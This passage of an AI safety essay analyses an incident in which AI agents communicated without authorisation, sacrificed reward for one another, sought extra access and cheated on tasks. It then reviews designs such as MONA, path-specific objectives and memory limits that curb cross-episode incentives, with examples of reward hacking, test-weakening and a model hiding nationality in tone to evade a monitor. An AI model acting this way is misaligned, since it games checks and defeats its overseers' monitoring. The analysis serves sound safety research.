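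Another reason, *Liquid intelligence* suggests, is that copies of one model have a strong incentive to cooperate. If every copy makes the same choice in the same position, the average copy could be better off if each volunteers when its own case is hopeless. Their choices are correlated much as in the game against one's past self, where cooperative learners tended to inherit the benefits of cooperation. This incentive would explain why agents helped others they had never met. But the small share of agents that ran on a different model also took part, so being exact copies can't be the whole explanation.

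Of the four explanations for why a session leaves a note, a habit learned in training and an objective limited to the shared project both fit these cases reasonably well. A wish for later reward fits if the agent counted the other runs as itself. An open-ended goal has less support. Some agents did begin seeking access and tools that might be useful to the group in general, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks. But those tools could also have helped the agents find a cheat, and the attack wound down before anyone could see what they would have done after finding one.

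### What training had reinforced

The investigators did not cover training, so the only detailed account of it comes from OpenAI, which searched past runs using AI monitors that read the models' reasoning. In the "Lessons for Alignment" section of its technical report, OpenAI describes several habits that training had rewarded in the research model or its predecessors.

Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, so the training algorithm reinforced the copying. Agents also probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on, especially when the tools they expected to use were missing or broken. OpenAI had also trained the model to be highly persistent.

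Training also reinforced improvised communication. An agent would write a note in a shared place, often as memory for itself. Another agent would find it, infer that others were present and start using the same place to collaborate. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious forms, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply. OpenAI calls these cases rare and believes they began as a generalisation from legitimate training, in which models use an official tool to work together on one task.

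It isn't obvious how reward would have strengthened this. If OpenAI scored each run separately, training would reinforce asking for answers, because the runs overlap and an answer can arrive in time to raise the asker's score. But as with hourly scores and the notebook, the agent that helped would gain nothing. It would fall behind if the algorithm compared the two agents' scores, as GRPO does for attempts at the same task. Yet Wijk and colleagues found that agents in July shared freely and didn't seem to take advantage of others' work. Answering may have taken so little effort that training barely discouraged it, or the willingness to answer may have had another source.

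*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes that the sacrifices came from shared reward. If five agents each submit an answer and each receives the total number of correct answers, an agent benefits from risking its own point whenever this is likely to gain the others more than one. Training encourages a note under the same condition, when *b* exceeds *c*. An agent trained this way might keep helping others in a test where scores aren't shared. If this is right, the incentivized episode in training would have covered the whole group, and the sacrifices in July would be a habit from that setting.

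The post supports this with older OpenAI projects in which agents shared team rewards, including one that played the video game Dota 2. It also cites an interview in which Cotra said some agents had solved their tasks legitimately and still helped the group. Those agents had little to lose by helping, but they didn't need a cheat either. OpenAI confirms that it trains models to collaborate, but doesn't explain in its report how it divided the reward among them. The proposal is plausible, but the published evidence can't establish it.

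A comment under the post proposes a simpler mechanism. Companies often train an agent to direct several helpers, and some reward the helpers for the director's result. A helper could earn that reward by following whatever instructions it finds, without estimating what the group needs. If shared reward taught the sacrifices, agents should volunteer more readily when they expect the group to gain more, whereas if following instructions did, they should do so when others press them. July's record contains both patterns, since some of the first volunteers acted on their own initiative and many later ones responded to recruiters.

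An experiment could vary the request and the benefit to others separately. Researchers would give some agents a firm request with little benefit to anyone else, and tell others about a large benefit without asking them to act. All the agents would need a good chance of passing their own tasks, so that volunteering was a real loss. OpenAI is in the best position to run this test, because it has the research model's weights and knows how it assigned the rewards.

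## Ways to keep cumulative work while limiting cross-episode incentives

OpenAI's agents used a software service to store information, which nobody had planned. A laboratory has more control over a notebook it provides deliberately. A note can become part of a longer scheme only if session 15 writes it and a later session reads it. Such notes become more common only if training rewards session 15 for what followed, or if the laboratory selects models or notes by how well later sessions did. Wiping both files every hour prevents this but also ends the project. Other designs block only one or two of the four steps (writing, reading, reward and selection) and try to keep the work going.

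### Rewarding a note for its predicted value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which stops later rewards from counting toward earlier actions. It credits an action at step *i* with *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is that step's own reward and *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens later.

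If each session counts as one step, the forty-session project would work like this:

1. Session 15 starts from the files that session 14 left and runs for its hour.
2. The automatic test scores the hour's own result.
3. The overseer reads what session 15 changed and estimates its value to the rest of the project.
4. The training algorithm adds the two numbers and applies the total to session 15's actions. Session 16's score never affects them.

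Suppose the agent in session 15 can leave a plain note, which lowers that session's score by 3 points and raises later scores by 5, or quietly weaken the speed test, which lowers the session's score by 1 point and raises later scores by 20. Under a single score for the whole project, weakening the test gains a net 19 points and the note only 2. Under MONA, an overseer might value the note at 4 points and see no use in the change to the test, so the note gains a net 1 point and the change loses 1. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the change as cheating, as long as it doesn't look like an improvement.

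The weakened test is an example of *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to set up such hacks. In their analysis, an agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path leads from its action through that thing to its reward. Such paths run through every later state and reward in ordinary training, but only through the immediate result and the overseer's approval in MONA. Session 15 could still gain by making its note look more useful than it is. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step hacks, because the model might pursue one for reasons other than its reward.

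### Correct tests that made the task trivial

The main experiment had two steps, and the first worked much like a handover. A model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but ignored whether the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

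Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also affected how training adjusted the test-writing.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. That program was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016 points. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. On average, it scored lower than the other model on its own tests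 but higher on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, an applicant's finances predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, because it conveyed nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the score stayed near 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to it.

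The original MONA experiments included longer sequences only in a small grid world, where an agent can block a camera with one box and then collect extra reward for pushing boxes into a hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA. But the approval in that test came from a perfect policy for the intended task. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original trained for about a million. Because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, the result doesn't settle whether MONA works with an imperfect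 overseer.

### What MONA would cost the project

MONA can teach a model only those long-range plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could produce a move like the one DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In the forty-session project, the code reorganisation in session 15 would earn approval only if the overseer could see that it would speed up later experiments. MONA can still improve on the overseer's own work. If approval equals the results an expert would achieve from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert, by the measured reward.

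Another drawback is the time the overseer would need. Comparing 16 copies of the 40-session project would mean judging 640 sessions, or 160 hours of work at fifteen minutes each, so a laboratory would probably use another model for most of the judging. An advantage is that each session's reward is complete soon after its hour ends. The laboratory could compare several attempts at session 15, all started from the same saved files, and update the model without waiting for session 40.

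A laboratory can also count rewards from a few later sessions and ignore any after that. In the grid world, extending the horizon tended to improve performance but also led the agent to block the camera more often.

MONA does not remove the selection link. If developers chose among several trained versions by how their projects ended, distant results would again influence which version is kept. Context swapping was an attempt to remove that link. A simpler precaution is to choose among versions by their scores on single sessions.

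### Does an overseer with foresight bring long-run aims back?

Like the hourly grader who rewarded helpful-looking notes, an overseer with foresight may teach a model goals that reach as far ahead as the overseer looks. MONA doesn't prevent this, because it is meant to produce models that can work towards distant results, and its theorem covers incentives, not the goals a model learns.

MONA limits how a model can gain reward in training by pursuing a distant aim. When a project gets a single score, training reinforces anything that raises later results, including methods nobody understands. Under MONA, a model that spends part of its hour on a hidden scheme loses reward in that hour, however well the scheme would have worked. The model could still learn a distant aim from steps the overseer approved, and later pursue it by other means when nobody is judging its work. The laboratory can reduce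 this risk by telling the overseer to count only benefits to the current project.

How the overseer arrives at the estimate also matters. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to session 15's note, they are:

| How the overseer values the note | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the project personally and judges whether the note would help | Rejects anything the overseer couldn't use |
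| Predicts how useful the note will be to the model's later sessions | Misses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
| Consults a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the project from the note and looks at the result | The note may steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
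| Lets the model finish the project in a simulation | Restores most of the incentives of ordinary training |
| Lets the model finish the real project | Is the same as ordinary training |

The MONA paper tested a version of the fourth method on the loan task. A separate model with fixed weights read each summary and made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on that signal. Methods such as Memory-R2 that score notes by later success belong near the bottom of the table, so a laboratory can't use them and keep MONA's protection.

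A laboratory could test whether its model had learned to aim for the project's success or for approval. It would tell some sessions that a later session will read the notebook but the overseer won't, and tell others that the overseer will read it but no later session will. A model aiming for the project's success should write a useful note in the first case, and one aiming for approval should write it in the second. A model that writes the note in both cases may be doing so out of habit.

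### Leaving the notebook out of the calculation

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a different change to the reward from MONA's. The reward still counts distant results, except those that come about through a chosen part of the world. They call that part *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily cause harm. A notebook fits this description, since it would be hard to write down in advance what a harmless one contains.

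Let *U*(*a*, *Z*) be the project's total score when session 15 takes action *a* and the notebook develops as *Z*. Ordinary training on the project's score uses *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *Z*ₐ is the notebook that results from *a*. A path-specific objective uses *U*(*a*, *Z*₀), where *Z*₀ is the notebook that would have resulted from some default action. To score session 15, the laboratory would run the later sessions with the repository as session 15 left it, but with the notebook from a project in which session 15 took the default action. Session 15 could then be rewarded for the later benefits of reorganising the code, but not for those of writing a note.

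In a toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The researchers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

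A session trained this way would use a helpful note if it found one, but would have no incentive to write one. Hourly scores produce the same imbalance, so the laboratory would need someone else to keep the notebook. The repository also remains a route to later reward. If the laboratory treated both files as delicate, the method would amount to scoring each hour separately.

Scoring would take 51 hours of running time, 26 to run the default project from session 15 to session 40 and 25 to run the mixed version. A faster approximation freezes the notebook as it was when session 15 began. In either case, the notebook might describe files that session 15 had since moved or deleted. Farquhar and colleagues point out that for effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't show what would have happened in such a mixed history. Designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. A laboratory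 that can copy its files and restart its sessions has something close to a simulation, though the runs would still differ by chance.

The method also assumes that the delicate part is stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to do harm. The researchers tested the method on the news recommender simulation from the context-swapping study, treating users' interests as the delicate part. Interests drifted less than with ordinary selection, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. But even random recommendations caused some drift. A research notebook is probably unstable too, since a single entry about a refund changed the behaviour of the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested.

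### A sealed room with a notebook

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep an agent that plans only for the current episode's reward, but change its setting. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, with a human operator who reads its output and enters its reward. Cohen et al. assume that no information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. The agent's reward for the episode is therefore settled before its actions can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing from power there.

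A notebook that outlasts the episode doesn't by itself invalidate this argument, because the agent already remembers all its earlier episodes and learns from them. Session 16 could likewise read session 15's notes, but session 15 would get no reward for what session 16 did with them. The design removes only the reward link between sessions, so they can still write and read notes.

The argument fails if a later session can change an earlier reward. Cohen and colleagues note that an advanced agent might suspect its reward is the number stored in the computer, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process that changes this number after the door opens. Their solution is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode, on the assumption that modelling outside events takes extra memory. A language model has no such built-in preference. Suppose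 the laboratory saved its hourly scores in the repository and trained on them at the end of the week. A note from session 15 that led session 16 to raise session 15's score would then increase session 15's reward. The laboratory can prevent this by storing scores where no session can edit them and finishing each training update before the next session begins.

A notebook also weakens one of their replies to an objection. The objection is that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. If session 16 has tools and automatically reads the notebook, doing nothing is no longer enough, and the operator would have to check or delete the notebook before the session starts.

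The support for this design consists of mathematical proofs about an idealised algorithm, which nobody could run because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. In the limit, the algorithm earns at least as much reward as a human mentor and, given the assumption about memory, probably has no goals outside the room. The proofs don't show that a language model trained on short episodes plans only for the current episode.

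The laboratory could copy the data and software needed for the forty sessions onto an isolated machine, since small networks don't take much computing power. Research that needs the internet, a shared cluster or experiments longer than an hour couldn't be done this way. Keeping information on the machine is also difficult, as the message board at OpenAI showed.

### What checked work can still carry

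If the laboratory keeps the model's weights fixed, no session receives a reward, so changing the reward has no effect. Notes can still carry an aim from one session to the next, so the laboratory has to limit what the memory store contains.

The strictest practical limit is to have a program save only the fastest algorithm that passes the test, along with its measured time. This removes most of the writing link, and on tasks that software can score it may reduce performance by only about a tenth, as estimated earlier. The hope is that later episodes can build on checked results without inheriting the aims of earlier ones.

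A training time given to three digits contains only about ten bits of information, and the program measures it independently, so a session has little room to use it to influence later ones. Code gives it far more room. Suppose session 15 divides the algorithm into parts and adds a placeholder function for spreading the work over many machines. The algorithm runs just as fast, so it passes the test. Session 16 sees what looks like an unfinished feature and starts to complete it. Session 20 builds its experiment on that feature, and by session 30 the project needs a computing cluster that nobody asked for, even though no note mentioned a plan and only session 15 needed to have one.

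That example is invented, but the coding experiment with MONA measured something similar. A model checked whether each test was correct, but not how much the tests covered. The repeated trivial test was correct each time, yet the choice of tests still determined what the program in the next step had to do. Work that passes a check can therefore still further a strategy through whatever the check leaves out.

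The laboratory can reduce the opportunities for this. Software could strip comments, rename variables and delete code that the tests never run, but the function that does nothing would survive because the tests run it. More thoroughly, the laboratory could give a fresh session a specification and the tests, and have it rewrite the algorithm without seeing the old code. This would probably remove the unwanted function, but it would use up a session, might introduce errors, and would lose structure that later sessions could have used.

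### People and readable notes

Having a person write the handover also cuts the writing link, because session 15 can then influence session 16 only through that person's judgement. This takes up the person's time, and the loan experiment suggests another weakness. The fixed model that made the decisions had no part in the scheme, yet it responded to the tone of the summaries. A person could likewise read that a line of research "raises serious questions" and pass on the doubt without noticing that the facts don't support it. It would be safer for people to look at the measurements and code before they read the model's account.

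Alex Mallen's post for Redwood Research recommends keeping memory in readable text so people can audit it. He warns that this may disadvantage a developer against competitors whose models store information in other forms, and that hiding a message in ordinary text may be easy. The loan experiment supports the second warning, because the monitor could read the entire summary and still found almost nothing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality raised the score, but the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model will write its notes openly just because the laboratory never penalized it for doing so.

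Changing the nationality on an application and checking whether the decision changed revealed something that reading had missed. A laboratory could test a notebook entry in a similar way. Someone would restate the entry's facts in neutral words, and the laboratory would run session 16 once with each version. If the choices differ, something other than the stated facts may be influencing the session, though the laboratory would need several runs of each version to rule out chance. Each run takes an hour, so it could test only a sample of entries.

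### Separate, expiring and absent memories

The laboratory can also limit what later sessions read from earlier ones. Redwood Research suggests countermeasures including several independent memories, periodic deletion, and running some copies of the model without memory. If all forty sessions share one notebook, a note is available to 19.5 later sessions on average, compared with 4.5 if the sessions are split into four groups of ten with a notebook each. The split could lead to repeated work, since each group might try session 6's failed experiment for itself, and the project would lose up to three more hours. The groups would also need separate repositories.

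Expiry dates are less effective than they look because later sessions can copy old notes into new entries. If entries disappear after five sessions, any session up to session 20 can copy session 15's note. The notes that last would be those that later sessions choose to copy, and this kind of selection is behind Mallen's worry about memetic spread. Deleting the whole notebook after every tenth session and restarting from checked results would stop the copying, but it would also delete records of failures and half-finished plans. Mallen notes that if a model was well behaved when first deployed, its developer can nearly always return it to that state.

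Mallen suggests monitoring the agent's actions with a copy of the model that can't access the agent's long-term memory, so that a persuasive note can't influence both. Asking the working model to inspect its own memory is less reliable, because reading a harmful note may persuade the model to agree with it. But the separate monitor may lack the context to recognise a bad action, and running it takes additional computing power.

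The laboratory could also rerun every tenth session with an empty notebook, which would add four hours, and compare the experiments the two runs choose. A useful notebook should change those choices, so a difference wouldn't necessarily be a sign of trouble, but someone would have to check whether the recorded results explain the difference. Mallen proposed his countermeasures without testing them, and he expected such research to become more productive once models made better use of long-term memory.
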